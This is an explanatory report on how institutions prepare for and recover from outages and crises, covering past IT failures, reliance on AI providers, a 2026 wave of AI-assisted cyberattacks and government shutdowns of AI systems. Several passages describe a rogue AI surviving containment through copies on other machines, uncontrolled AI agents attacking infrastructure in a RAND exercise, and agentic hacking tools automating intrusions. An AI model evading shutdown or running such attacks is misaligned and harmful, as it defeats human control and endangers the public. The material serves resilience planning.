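A 2019 analysis by Saira Ghafur and colleagues in *npj Digital Medicine* found that infected hospitals admitted about 6% fewer patients a day during the WannaCry attack, with no detectable rise in deaths. Over a week, that adds up to a small loss, about 42% of one normal day's admissions. But the average doesn't show how urgently patients needed care. Those affected included at least 139 people whose urgent referrals for possible cancer the NHS cancelled or delayed.

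Luck helped here too, in a way the NHS could not have planned on. On the first evening, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins registered a web address he had found in the malware's code, and registering it turned out to stop the malware spreading.

### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike, not an attack, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but computers that had already crashed couldn't download the correction, so technicians usually had to start each one in a recovery mode and delete a file by hand. If the disk was encrypted, they also needed a recovery key, and some organisations had stored their keys on servers that had crashed as well. Six days after the outage, CrowdStrike reported that more than 97% of its customers' Windows systems were running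 again.

Services did not always return to normal once their computers were working again. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and put the cost at around $500 million, while its main US rivals recovered sooner. Delta's crew-tracking software couldn't keep up with all the changes after the shutdown, so the airline had aircraft and staff but struggled to match them.

Backlogs can last much longer than the fault that caused them. If a laboratory stops for two days and can afterwards process only 10% more samples than arrive each day, it needs 20 days to catch up. A recovery target that only counts the time until the computers restart would miss most of that delay. Staff can shorten the delay by deciding which samples to drop or send elsewhere, preferably before storage is full.

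The affected machines made up less than 1% of all Windows computers, but many belonged to large organisations that people depend on. A 2025 study in *JAMA Network Open* found signs of disruption at 759 of the 2,232 US hospitals it examined. Computers running Linux or macOS kept working, and so did Windows machines with another company's security software. A hospital that had put different products on its main and backup systems could have switched between them. But it would have had to pay for two products, train staff on both and fix flaws in each.

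Releasing updates in stages costs less than buying duplicates of every system. If a supplier sends an update to 1% of its customers first and waits an hour, a fault like the one that caused the CrowdStrike outage should affect few of them. The other 99% wait an hour longer for protection, which seems reasonable for all but the most urgent fixes. CrowdStrike introduced staged releases after the outage.

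### When the AI model is what stops

An organisation that uses AI for essential work can lose it in several ways, and the same backup doesn't suit them all.

| Event | Likely notice | Likely length | Does a second AI supplier help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider has an outage | None | Hours | Yes, unless both fail for the same reason |
| Provider withdraws a model | Days to months | Permanent | Yes, after testing |
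| Government orders a shutdown | Possibly none | Unknown | Only if the order doesn't cover it |

Outages of AI services are routine. On 10 June 2025, an ordinary update cut many of OpenAI's servers off from the network, and ChatGPT took most of the day to recover fully. On 18 November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, a company that protects and directs web traffic, interrupted both ChatGPT and Claude, so a business that had paid for both in case one failed could have lost them at the same time.

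A second supplier helps less when the same cause can take down both. Suppose each of two suppliers is down 2% of the time. If their failures are independent, both are down together 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04%, of the time. If one failure in ten has a cause that hits both, they are down together about 0.23% of the time, nearly six times as much. The second supplier still removes almost nine-tenths of the downtime, but a buyer should ask which cloud and network companies the two have in common. The backup also needs spare capacity. When ChatGPT failed on 4 June 2024, Claude and Perplexity had trouble the same morning, and TechCrunch suggested that ChatGPT's users might have overloaded them.

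When a provider withdraws an AI model, the loss is usually less sudden than an outage, but it doesn't end on its own. Anthropic promises customers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model. In June 2025, however, the coding company Windsurf said that Anthropic had cut most of its direct access to several Claude models with less than five days' notice. Two months later, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on the day it launched GPT-5, then restored it for paying users after complaints. A replacement may be better overall and still handle a particular task differently, so a hospital would have to repeat its safety checks before relying on it. The hospital could avoid forced replacements by running an open-weight model on its own computers, but it would then have to maintain and secure the model itself.

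Italy had a small test of an official shutdown in 2023. At the end of March, its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries and found that Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while the use of tools for bypassing internet blocks rose. The quick recovery is only partly reassuring, because some programmers had probably found a way past the block, which a hospital couldn't lawfully plan to do, and because companies in 2023 had not yet built much of their work around AI.

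### Making a shutdown survivable

A government that had lost control of an AI system might have to shut down infrastructure as well as the system itself. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) sorts containment measures by how much infrastructure they disrupt. The mildest affect at most one data centre. More severe ones shut down cloud regions or parts of the internet, and the most extreme stop electricity and production. Gruetzemacher warns that losing digital infrastructure for days could severely disrupt supply chains, and that cutting power would directly endanger lives.

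Gruetzemacher argues for what he calls resilience to containment measures, which means preparing society to withstand the response to an incident as well as the incident itself. He gives priority to food, medicines and power. Officials who expect the damage from a shutdown to be manageable are more likely to order one when they need to. Under the cost-loss rule, for example, a shutdown that would cost $50 billion and prevent a $1 trillion loss is worth ordering if the chance of that loss exceeds 5%. If fallbacks reduce the cost to $20 billion, the threshold falls to 2%, and officials can act on weaker evidence.

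Governments may also have to keep a shutdown in place for longer than they would like. Gruetzemacher points out that reconnecting everything before removing the threat would undo the shutdown, since copies of the AI system may have survived on other machines. He suggests restarting computers in a restricted "safe mode" while investigators check them. Hospitals and food distributors therefore can't assume that an official shutdown will end as quickly as an ordinary outage.

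He considers this kind of preparation politically easier than slowing AI development. Stocks of food and medicine also help in floods, wars and cyberattacks, so a government has reason to buy them even if it doesn't believe in rogue AI. But the paper says that no state has acted on the research into feeding people after a global catastrophe, which suggests that preparation is still politically difficult. It does not estimate what the preparations would cost. Less harmful shutdowns are also easier to misuse, so legal limits on emergency powers become more important as the fallbacks improve.

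An official could start with the much smaller job of asking essential services how long they can manage without each major AI model. If a law allows a 72-hour suspension and a hospital can manage only 24 hours without its AI scheduling, either the hospital needs a better fallback or the suspension order needs an exemption. No continuity plan would help in Gruetzemacher's most extreme cases, in which nobody can regain control.

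### Fallbacks that depend on human skill

Manual procedures work in all these situations, as long as people can still carry them out. Maersk's staff could use them to move containers partly because much of the industry still ran on paper. A company that has used AI for ten years may have few people who remember how to work without it.

Some evidence suggests that skills fade much sooner. In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues followed experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before AI was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so a heavier workload or different patients could explain part of the drop. Still, a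 fall of six percentage points within months is large enough to concern a hospital that relies on its doctors as the backup when AI is unavailable.

New staff who rely on AI may never learn to do the work without it. In a 2026 experiment at Anthropic, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar coding tool. Those who had an AI assistant scored 50% on a test afterwards, compared with 67% for those without one. The test came straight after a short task, so it did not measure how skills develop over a career.

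In the earlier triangle, if the fallback declines from 70% to 60% of normal service, the loss rises from 150 to 200 percentage-point days. Managers may not notice the decline, because the fallback is idle until they need it. Regular work without AI would maintain the skill and show how well the fallback performs, though work would be slower on those days. For tasks where AI improves results, such as finding growths, hospitals would also need to make sure that patients examined on practice days don't get worse care.

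### How much redundancy is worth buying?

Redundancy costs money every year and may never pay off. The triangle helps a company work out a sensible limit on that spending. Suppose each percentage-point day costs the company £20,000, and a failure like the one in the example happens once every ten years. A fallback that saves 150 percentage-point days is then worth £3 million per failure, or £300,000 a year. Faster recovery on its own is worth the same, but if the company already has the fallback, it saves only another 75 percentage-point days, worth £150,000 a year. The two measures together are therefore worth £450,000 a year, and a company that budgets £600,000 by adding their separate values will spend too much.

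Some measures are so cheap that the exact odds of needing them hardly matter. Maersk lost at least $250 million in a crisis of about ten days, or $25 million a day. At that rate, the four weeks that the Lagos copy may have saved were worth $700 million. Keeping and testing an offline copy probably costs less than $1 million a year, but even at that price it would be worthwhile if such an attack came once in 700 years. The daily rate is rough because losses don't rise evenly with time, but a copy would still be worthwhile if the true rate were much lower.

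A full second set of suppliers is harder to justify. It costs far more, gives attackers more systems to break into, and is less valuable when the same problem can disable both sets. A company might reasonably buy one for payments or intensive care and rely on offline backups and paper for everything else. For AI, the cheapest first step is often to design systems so that staff can switch models without rebuilding the surrounding software, and to test an alternative model before they need it.

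Companies will tend to spend too little on resilience, even if they calculate their own costs and benefits correctly, because much of the loss from an outage falls on other people. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the CrowdStrike outage cost the largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion. That figure does not count losses to stranded passengers or to patients whose care was postponed. These losses to others are the best argument for compulsory limits on disruption. Banks already have such limits, but few hospitals, airlines or AI providers face a comparable rule, even though a bank's recovery may depend on an AI provider's.

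## How did institutions cope when AI sped up cyberattacks in 2026?

In April 2026, institutions received a clear public warning that AI models could carry out much of a cyberattack on their own. Attacks using such models became widespread about six months later. This episode is the clearest test so far of how well institutions adapt when time is short.

### The warning and the head start

On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would give only approved partners access, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. That month, AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete AISI's 32-step simulated attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The simulation had no active defenders, so the result mattered most to organisations with weak defences.

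Under a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic let about 50 organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, use the model to find and fix flaws in widely used software before attackers had a similar tool. OpenAI's Daybreak programme also finds flaws and helps to patch them, according to ITPro's *Security firms face doubling in incidents thanks to AI*. Anthropic did not expect the head start to last, saying in April that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate".

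In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with more safeguards. ITPro reports that both models went out of service within days because users might be able to bypass the safeguards, and that the US government put export controls on them for three weeks. These measures restricted access to the two closed models but not to open-weight models.

By late April, British officials had written to warn operators in energy, water and telecoms, according to iPress' *Британія попереджає про нову еру кібератак на тлі розвитку штучного інтелекту*, a Ukrainian report that relays Politico. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of software updates as AI uncovered old flaws, The Record reported. Over the summer, Anthropic disclosed that two-thirds of the accounts it had banned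 for hacking were using Claude to write malware.

### From warning to widespread attack

In July, a developer calling themselves "Autumn-27" published ARTEX, free software for authorised security testing that uses AI agents to automate stages of a cyberattack. It has no AI model of its own and connects to models from other companies. NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* reports that, according to the FBI, attackers have misused ARTEX since at least August. The developer withdrew it on 8 October, but copies still circulate.

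| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after the warning |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview | 0 |
| 10 June | CISA shortens the deadline for fixing dangerous flaws | 64 |
| July | The developer publishes ARTEX | 85–115 |
| August | First known misuse of ARTEX | 116–146 |
| September | The UK begins to see a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks | 147–176 |
| October | Many security firms report a surge in breaches | 177–207 |
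| 13 November | The FBI issues an alert about ARTEX | 220 |
| 30 November | CISA issues an alert about agentic offensive frameworks, and the FBI starts its Countershift campaign | 237 |

Institutions therefore had about four months before the first known misuse of ARTEX and about six before the October surge. Epoch AI also estimates the adaptation buffer at four months, but the match is partly a coincidence, because attackers did not wait for an open-weight model as good as Mythos Preview. The FBI found that they mostly used Chinese models, above all DeepSeek's cheap Flash models. Better software for directing agents made models already in circulation more dangerous, which Toner had said could happen. An official who watched only the gap between open-weight and closed models would have missed this added danger.

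The invented time budget from the first section illustrates what an institution can do in six months. If both institutions in that example had started on 7 April, the unprepared one would have finished on 3 November, after the surge. The one with authority agreed and resources stocked in advance would have finished on 21 July, before the first known misuse.

### What institutions did with the time

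The main US measure before the attacks was Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which CISA (2026) issued on 10 June. It tells federal civilian agencies to fix the most dangerous flaws quickly and lets them put off the rest. HSToday's *CISA Issues New Directive* gives the shortest deadline as three days. Agencies set priorities by asking four questions:

- Can people reach the affected system from the internet?
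- Are attackers already exploiting the flaw?
- Can they automate the attack?
- How much control would they gain?

In some cases, agencies must also check whether they were breached before installing the fix. One reason CISA gave for the directive is that AI may shorten the time between the release of a fix and the first attacks.

This is a sensible way to handle a patch wave, since no team can install everything at once. But the directive binds only federal civilian agencies, so a hospital or a water company could ignore it. Compliance may also have been incomplete. El Balad's *FBI يطلق برنامجاً لمواجهة الهجمات السيبرانية المدعومة بالذكاء الاصطناعي* reports that on 25 November, 168 days after the directive, the White House announced that federal agencies must fix high-risk flaws within three days. The new rule may cover more systems, but it would be odd to announce that deadline if every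 agency had been meeting one since June. The White House also said it was adding more than 200 staff at CISA and planned to add over 400 more. Adding them by the summer would have been more useful, because new staff take time to recruit and train.

The UK funded longer projects. ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* lists £60 million for the first phase of a national "Cyber Shield" and £70 million for a centre to look for vulnerabilities across the economy. techUK's *NCSC Annual Review* reports that officials in a pilot used AI to search government code and found hundreds of potential problems. Cyber Shield is a five-year programme, so it could not have been ready by October.

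The UK's National Cyber Security Centre also forecast on 3 November that attackers would probably use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on the country's critical infrastructure by 2028. Just over three weeks later, Switzerland confirmed that AI agents had already broken into two infrastructure operators there. The forecast may still prove accurate, because it was about a more specific event in another country, but a manager who took 2028 as the start of the danger would have prepared far too late. The centre's chief executive gave a more useful warning the same week, when he spoke of a possible unprecedented rise in incidents "in the coming months".

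### When defenders found the flaw first

In October, two security teams working with AI found critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that about 70% of websites use. The flaws could let a stranger take control of a web server. One team was using OpenAI's models under an initiative called Patch the Planet. Defenders found the flaws before attackers did, which was the purpose of their head start.

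The response to the PHP flaws went badly. Sundararajan's *Black October* describes how details leaked before PHP's maintainers had a fix ready, and how volunteers did much of the repair work. The first fix did not cover older versions of PHP. Cloudflare saw thousands of attempts to exploit the flaws in the ten hours before the announcement. Hindustan Times' *The internet is under attack, and we have very few answers* quotes Cloudflare's chief executive as saying that attempts reached hundreds of thousands within two hours of the announcement, and later millions. Some European governments took their websites offline until they could install a fix.

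AI had made flaws faster to find but not faster to fix, so a programme that pays only for finding them can leave maintainers with more urgent repairs than they can handle. Paying maintainers and helping them keep a flaw secret until the fix is ready may be as valuable as paying for the search. As with Europe's drug warnings, nobody can say how much harm Glasswing and Daybreak prevented.

### The ConnectWise compromise

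ConnectWise sells software to companies that manage other firms' computers. In October, attackers took over its backup service's access to customers' Microsoft cloud accounts. They tried to sign in to more than 2,250 customers' accounts, making about 2,900 attempts a minute, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft*. Microsoft attributes the attack to a Chinese state group using ARTEX. Beijing regularly denies conducting or condoning such theft, according to CNA's *Chinese-linked hackers compromise ConnectWise, target hundreds in global attack, Microsoft says*.

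| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 October | ConnectWise notices suspicious activity |
| 16 October, about 17:00 | It publishes a first notice |
| 16 October, 19:00 | The security firm Huntress has confirmed unauthorised sign-ins at 162 customers |
| 17 October, 05:00 | ConnectWise shuts off its backup service |
| 17 October, about 13:00 | It takes two more services offline |
| 19 October | Huntress counts more than 300 customers with successful sign-ins |
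| 22 October | ConnectWise announces that it has begun to restore the backup service in phases |

The times come mainly from ITPro's *ConnectWise breach*. The count of victims may have risen after the shutdown because investigators found earlier sign-ins, so it doesn't show how many customers a faster decision would have protected. Still, 12 hours passed between the notice and the shutdown, four times as long as the quickest intrusions with ARTEX.

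That comparison uses the best-known figure from the FBI's alert, the under three hours that some attackers took to go from choosing a target to gaining privileged (administrator-level) access. International Business Times' *FBI Sounds Alarm as Artex AI Hacking Tool Breaches Networks* stresses that the FBI was describing the fastest cases, not the average. Still, such speed was probably not a one-off, since Microsoft's account of the wider ConnectWise campaign says the group often needed less than three hours.

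The shutdown left customers without their backup service in the middle of an attack. ConnectWise said the stored backups were intact. But disconnecting the service did not reverse changes the attackers had already made inside customers' accounts, so each customer had to check its own, which created urgent work for hundreds of teams.

### Which breaches involved AI?

Security specialists called October "Black October" because so much went wrong that month. The label covers attacks whether or not officials have found AI tools in them, and at least one problem that defenders discovered.

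| Incident | What connects it to AI |
|---|---|
| ConnectWise | Microsoft and the FBI say the attackers used ARTEX, and ConnectWise accepts this |
| South Korean financial institutions (personal data of about 67,000 people) | The FBI says the attackers used ARTEX |
| Five Swiss organisations | The Swiss cyber agency says the attackers used AI agents |
| UK Department for Work and Pensions | The prime minister said the attackers used AI |
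| Canadian government systems | The government said AI attacks had hit them |
| PHP flaws | Defenders used AI to find them, which doesn't show how many attackers used it |
| Theft of about $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance | The FBI blames North Korea, which does not settle whether the thieves used AI |
| Breaches at several US departments, the CIA and the FBI | They happened in the same weeks |

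The last row is the hardest to judge. CISA has confirmed "numerous" incidents involving agentic offensive frameworks at federal agencies, state and local governments, and infrastructure operators. *CISA responding to 'numerous' AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026) lists breaches at the departments of Defense, Treasury, Transportation, Justice and Agriculture, but a CISA spokesperson would not say how many federal agencies the AI tools had affected. Some of those breaches may well have involved AI, but nobody outside government can tell which, so other managers can't learn much from them.

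Switzerland's cyber agency confirmed five attacks with AI agents, four of them successful. Three of the five targeted infrastructure operators, and two of those succeeded without causing major disruption, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026).

The four-out-of-five success rate is probably too high, because organisations are much more likely to notice and report a break-in than a failed attempt. Success rates based on all the organisations attackers targeted are much lower. According to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide*, the security company CrowdStrike says that one Chinese espionage group used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations and compromised at least nine. That is about one in 22, although CrowdStrike may not have seen every success.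 Microsoft also says that most of the targeting in the ConnectWise campaign failed.

### Old weaknesses, many more attempts

CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) states that these tools let attackers work faster, choose more targets and try more ways in, but that the techniques they use and the flaws they target remain the same. British officials reached a similar conclusion and listed familiar weaknesses, such as default passwords and credentials that programmers had left in shared code. The South Korean institutions lacked basic protections such as multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity.

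Amazon reported a possible exception, in which Chinese hackers allegedly used Cairn, another of these frameworks, to discover a previously unknown flaw while breaking into Asian universities. One alleged case doesn't overturn CISA's finding, but the finding may not hold for long, because the PHP discoveries show that AI can find such flaws.

CISA therefore recommends mostly old defences: keeping systems off the internet where possible, installing updates promptly, requiring multifactor authentication, giving each account only the access it needs, and dividing networks so that an intruder can't reach everything. Institutions that have put these measures off don't need any new invention to adopt them, though they could have done most of this before April.

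Attackers who make many more attempts can do more harm even if each attempt is less likely to succeed. Suppose a gang of skilled hackers can attack 20 organisations a month and breaks into a fifth of them, which makes four victims. If AI agents let the gang attack 1,000 and only 2% of the attacks succeed, there are 20 victims. Florian Roth, a security researcher cited in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends*, argues that small organisations used to be fairly safe because skilled attackers had no time for them. With agents, attackers no longer have to spend that time themselves. Roth recommends "defensive minimalism", which means removing every service, account and connection that staff don't really need. Some people will lose things they find useful, so managers have to be willing to annoy them.

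Faster attacks put the most pressure on decisions. Roth points out that an alert can arrive in seconds, while the decision to take an important system offline can still take an hour. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, held a private briefing with more than 800 security chiefs, some of whom had suffered such attacks. In its draft advice, the Alliance says the hardest gaps are organisational, including approval chains that require a human signature, response teams built for one incident at a time, and buying processes that can't adopt a new defence within two to four weeks.

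The Legal 500's *FBI Warns Of AI-Driven Cyberattacks Operating At "Machine Speed"* (2026) suggests that organisations automate some containment steps or approve them in advance, with safeguards. CISA likewise wants each organisation to name people who may carry out tested containment measures without asking for permission. If an attack takes three hours and a technician spends the first two looking for a director to approve a shutdown, little time is left to contain it.

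Attackers' current tools trade stealth for speed, so they often set off decoys and other alarms. This helps defenders only if somebody is ready to act on the alarm, and attackers will probably adjust.

### When every victim calls at once

Most organisations don't employ specialists who can investigate a serious break-in, so they hire an outside firm after an attack. In October, many of them needed help in the same week. On 29 October alone, the Israeli firm Sygnia turned away as many victims as it had from January to June, its chief executive told Reuters. The Business Times published the Reuters survey of 16 security, technology and insurance firms as *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge*.

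| Firm | October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sygnia | Attacks tripled from a year earlier |
| Cisco | Incidents more than double the 2026 average |
| Kroll | Incidents up 72% from a year earlier |
| LevelBlue | Up 60% |
| Rapid7 | Up 41%, but severe incidents level |
| Booz Allen Hamilton | Up 27% |
| Sophos | Incidents flat, but billable hours up 23% |
| Huntress | Incidents flat |

The survey is good evidence that the industry was short of staff, but weaker evidence for any particular rise in attacks. If three firms turn away the same victim, all three may count the request, while a firm that is already full can't record many more incidents however many people call. The firms also sell protection against the threat they describe. Rapid7's Christiaan Beek was wary of the claim that AI had overwhelmed defenders, because his firm saw minor intrusions climb for a year but no increase in severe ones.

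Even a moderate rise in demand can cause a long queue. Suppose a firm can handle 100 cases a week and normally gets 90. If demand rises by 30% for four weeks, it gets 117 a week and ends the period with 68 cases waiting. When demand returns to normal, the firm can clear ten of the waiting cases a week, so the queue lasts almost seven more weeks, and victims who ask for help during that time could still have to wait.

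The Legal 500 advises organisations to arrange contracts with incident responders in advance. This is good advice for any single organisation, but mostly because it gets that organisation helped before others. If every hospital has a contract with the same few firms, there will still be too few responders when many hospitals are attacked at once. A government that wants surge capacity has to add people, for example by training public-sector staff or reservists, and decide beforehand whom they should help first.

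Criminals also ran short of people. When one American firm agreed to pay a ransom, the gang replied that it was too busy and would come back when it had capacity.

### Alerts that followed the surge

The FBI issued its alert about ARTEX on 13 November. This was between 74 and 104 days after the first misuse it knew of and 23 days after Microsoft published its findings on ConnectWise. CISA issued a broader alert on 30 November. The delay may look longer in hindsight, since investigators often work out only later that several incidents involved the same tool. But the FBI could have sent a shorter, less certain notice earlier, as Europe's drug agency does when it describes a new substance to laboratories before anyone has assessed the risk.

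On the day of CISA's alert, the FBI began Countershift, a campaign that runs until 1 March 2027 and involves all 55 of its field offices, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Launches Countershift to Combat AI-Driven Cyber-Attacks*. It advises organisations on six tasks, which MeriTalk's *FBI Launches 90-Day Countershift Cyber Defense Campaign* sets out:

- act against automated intrusions at machine speed;
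- control the passwords and keys that software uses;
- check software updates before installing them;
- limit what AI tools may do, and use them for defence;
- confirm the identity of staff, applicants and suppliers;
- keep essential services running during an attack.

The first task includes deciding who can act in an emergency, which an organisation can do in an afternoon and could have done in April. Countershift may still prevent a lot of harm, because the attacks were continuing when it started and field offices can reach small organisations that don't read federal alerts. It is too early to know how many organisations have acted on the advice.

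### Encryption: a warning with a plan behind it

On the same day, 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on encryption that set off a much faster official response. Encryption is the mathematics that keeps bank payments, messages and software updates secure. A large enough quantum computer could break much of the encryption now in use. None exists yet, but governments have been moving to "post-quantum" methods designed to resist one. The papers describe a theoretical way for quantum computers to attack the mathematics behind two of the new US post-quantum standards.

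The result does not break either standard. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reports that a panel of 21 independent cryptographers found that, at the sizes the standards use, the method would need far more computing power than the best previously known attacks, which are also impractical. Anthropic said the work had no practical consequences for today's security systems, but that its long-term confidence in the two standards had fallen.

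Two days later, the NSA told operators of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" the move to post-quantum encryption. It called discoveries by AI companies and progress in quantum computing a "significant threat". The same day, it also said in a joint statement that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports.

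The two statements are compatible because changing encryption is slow. NIST cryptographer Dustin Moody says past transitions took 10 to 15 years, according to The Korea Times' *Why the race is on to protect encryption* (2026). NIST published its first post-quantum standards in 2024, so a transition at the usual pace would finish between 2034 and 2039. Some experts see a significant chance of a quantum computer powerful enough to break current encryption between 2029 and 2031, so institutions need to act well before the danger arrives, as with London's flood defences.

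For some data, that time has already passed. The NSA says adversaries are collecting encrypted information now in order to read it later. The cryptographer Michele Mosca put the problem as a simple inequality. Data are at risk if

x + y > z,

where x is the number of years the data must stay secret, y the years the migration will take, and z the years until somebody can break the old encryption. If a hospital's records must stay secret for ten years and a quantum computer arrives in 2031, the hospital needed to finish its migration by 2021. It can't recover what somebody has already copied, but each year of delay exposes another year of records.

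Adopting the new standards sooner makes sense even though they may have a weakness, because the old methods have a known and far more serious weakness against quantum computers. Officials and independent experts also want organisations to build systems that let them replace one encryption method with another without rebuilding everything else. That would protect them if a later discovery breaks one of the new standards.

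The NSA could respond within two days because NIST had already published standards and a White House memo in June had set deadlines for federal agencies. The most important systems had to adopt post-quantum key agreement by the end of 2030 and post-quantum digital signatures by the end of 2031, while the rest had until 2035. Officials only had to tell people to carry out an existing plan faster. In the autumn attacks, by contrast, many institutions were still deciding who was allowed to disconnect a server.

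The comparison makes the encryption response look a little better than it was, because nobody was using the new method to attack anyone and the company that found it chose to publish. Issuing advice in two days is also much easier than following it. Cloudflare says 73% of the human traffic on its network already uses post-quantum encryption, but browsers and large websites can update without users noticing. Specialised devices and older applications often have their own encryption built in, and their owners have to find and replace each one separately.

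## How do institutions stay ready between crises?

Officials spent years working on the move to post-quantum encryption while nothing was going wrong, but few emergency plans get that much care. A plan is usually at its best soon after a disaster, when people remember what failed and money is easy to get, and then it gets worse through neglect.

### Why preparedness decays

Institutions struggle to stay ready between crises partly because nobody sees the disasters that preparation prevented. In a 2009 study of US elections, Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found that voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief after a natural disaster but not for spending on preparedness beforehand. They estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness saved about $15 in later damage. Politicians who want to be re-elected therefore have an incentive to wait for a disaster and then spend on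 relief.

Households also let their preparations lapse between crises. Justin Gallagher found in 2014 that the number of flood insurance policies in US communities rose by about 9% after a flood and returned to its old level within nine years, though the chance of another flood had presumably not fallen.

In 2006, when officials feared a bird flu pandemic, California bought three mobile hospitals and a stock of ventilators and masks for more than $200 million. It stopped funding them in 2011, during a budget crisis, to save up to $5.8 million a year, as the Los Angeles Times and Reveal reported in 2020. The decision probably looked reasonable, because the bird flu pandemic had not come and the equipment seemed like a waste of money.

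Plans also become harder to carry out as the people who practised them leave. Suppose a fifth of a crisis team changes jobs each year. Three years after an exercise, only 51% of those who took part are still there. If a shutdown depends on four particular people who practised it then, the chance that all four remain is about 7%, assuming they leave independently.

Contingency plans for AI go out of date faster than most. If METR's time horizon, a measure of how long a task AI can complete, kept doubling every four months, it would double nine times in three years, growing about 500-fold. A scenario that seemed far-fetched when planners wrote it could be commonplace by the next rehearsal.

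Institutions sometimes disband the teams that prepare for crises, even when one has just happened. In August 2026, soon after disclosing the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed its models' risks, according to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*, citing the Financial Times. Other teams may have taken over the work, but outsiders can't easily check whether they have.

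### What an exercise can show

In a tabletop exercise, people talk through an imaginary emergency while a facilitator tells them about new developments. In a live exercise, they carry out some of the response, such as restoring a backup. The US government's first tabletop exercise on an AI security incident, held in June 2024, lasted four hours and involved more than 50 experts, according to HS Today's *CISA, JCDC, Government and Industry Partners Conduct AI Tabletop Exercise*. It was meant to inform CISA's guide to sharing information during such incidents, published the following January.

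Exercises are good at finding gaps in a plan. If no participant knows who has the authority to order a cloud company to disconnect a model, that gap is real even if the scenario is unlikely. Exercises are much worse at showing that a plan works, because the players know it is an exercise and the attacker follows a script. Even if exercises were as hard as real emergencies, after a plan passed four in a row we could be 95% confident only that its failure rate was no higher than 53%.

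RAND has run a series called "Day After AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person, although experts disagree about the definition. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of one scenario, which began in spring 2025. Each run took two hours, required no preparation and had 11 to 14 players, who acted as the president's most senior security advisers. Current or former US officials filled 17 of the 50 places, and analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled the rest. One group consisted entirely of officials, while another had nine junior analysts among its 12 players.

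The scenario opens with a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, which kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible. The players' advice depended heavily on whom they suspected.

| Suspected attacker | What the players wanted to do |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and prepare for Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait |
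| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably including China |
| A rogue AI agent | Work with China at once to lock down networks |

A president can hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help, so players looked for steps that made sense whoever was to blame. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous machines.

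In the second half, a week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are spreading around the world. Every group wanted to shut down only particular systems, but doubted that the government knew which ones to choose or could shut them down. Every group also wanted a way to counterattack, and ideas ranged from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. In the two groups that discussed public messaging, players disagreed about whether to encourage civilians to destroy machines that might be dangerous.

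The same gaps appeared with four different sets of players, which is fairly good evidence that the gaps are real. It is weaker evidence about which gap matters most, since a story about hijacked robots will naturally make people want an off switch for robots. A player's wish for a tool also doesn't show that the tool would help. Smith and colleagues suggest running the scenario again with some of the missing tools supplied, such as a quick way to identify the attacker. Comparing groups with and without a tool would come closer to testing whether it helps, but would take far more than four runs.

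All the groups in the exercise thought a private channel to China about rogue AI would be useful. The US announced an AI incident channel with China in September 2026. There is no sign that the exercise led to it, but players in future exercises could now practise using it.

AI companies also rehearse for crises. Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reports that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies have been privately working through what might follow a catastrophic AI event. They think the most likely such event is a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water. OpenAI confirmed that it holds preparedness exercises but said it does not treat the scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

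The planning Curi describes mainly concerns public anger and the laws that might follow, and much of it consists of educating members of Congress. This could be useful, because legislators in a crisis tend to turn to whatever proposal is ready. But if the companies have written most of the ready proposals, Congress may have little time to learn what those proposals omit. Preparing for hearings also doesn't help a water company restore its pumps.

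### Exercise Cygnus and its 22 lessons

An exercise improves readiness only if somebody fixes the problems it reveals. In October 2016, more than 950 people from across the UK took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day rehearsal for an influenza pandemic built around four simulated meetings of the government's crisis committee. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Full Report* (2024) describes what happened after the exercise.

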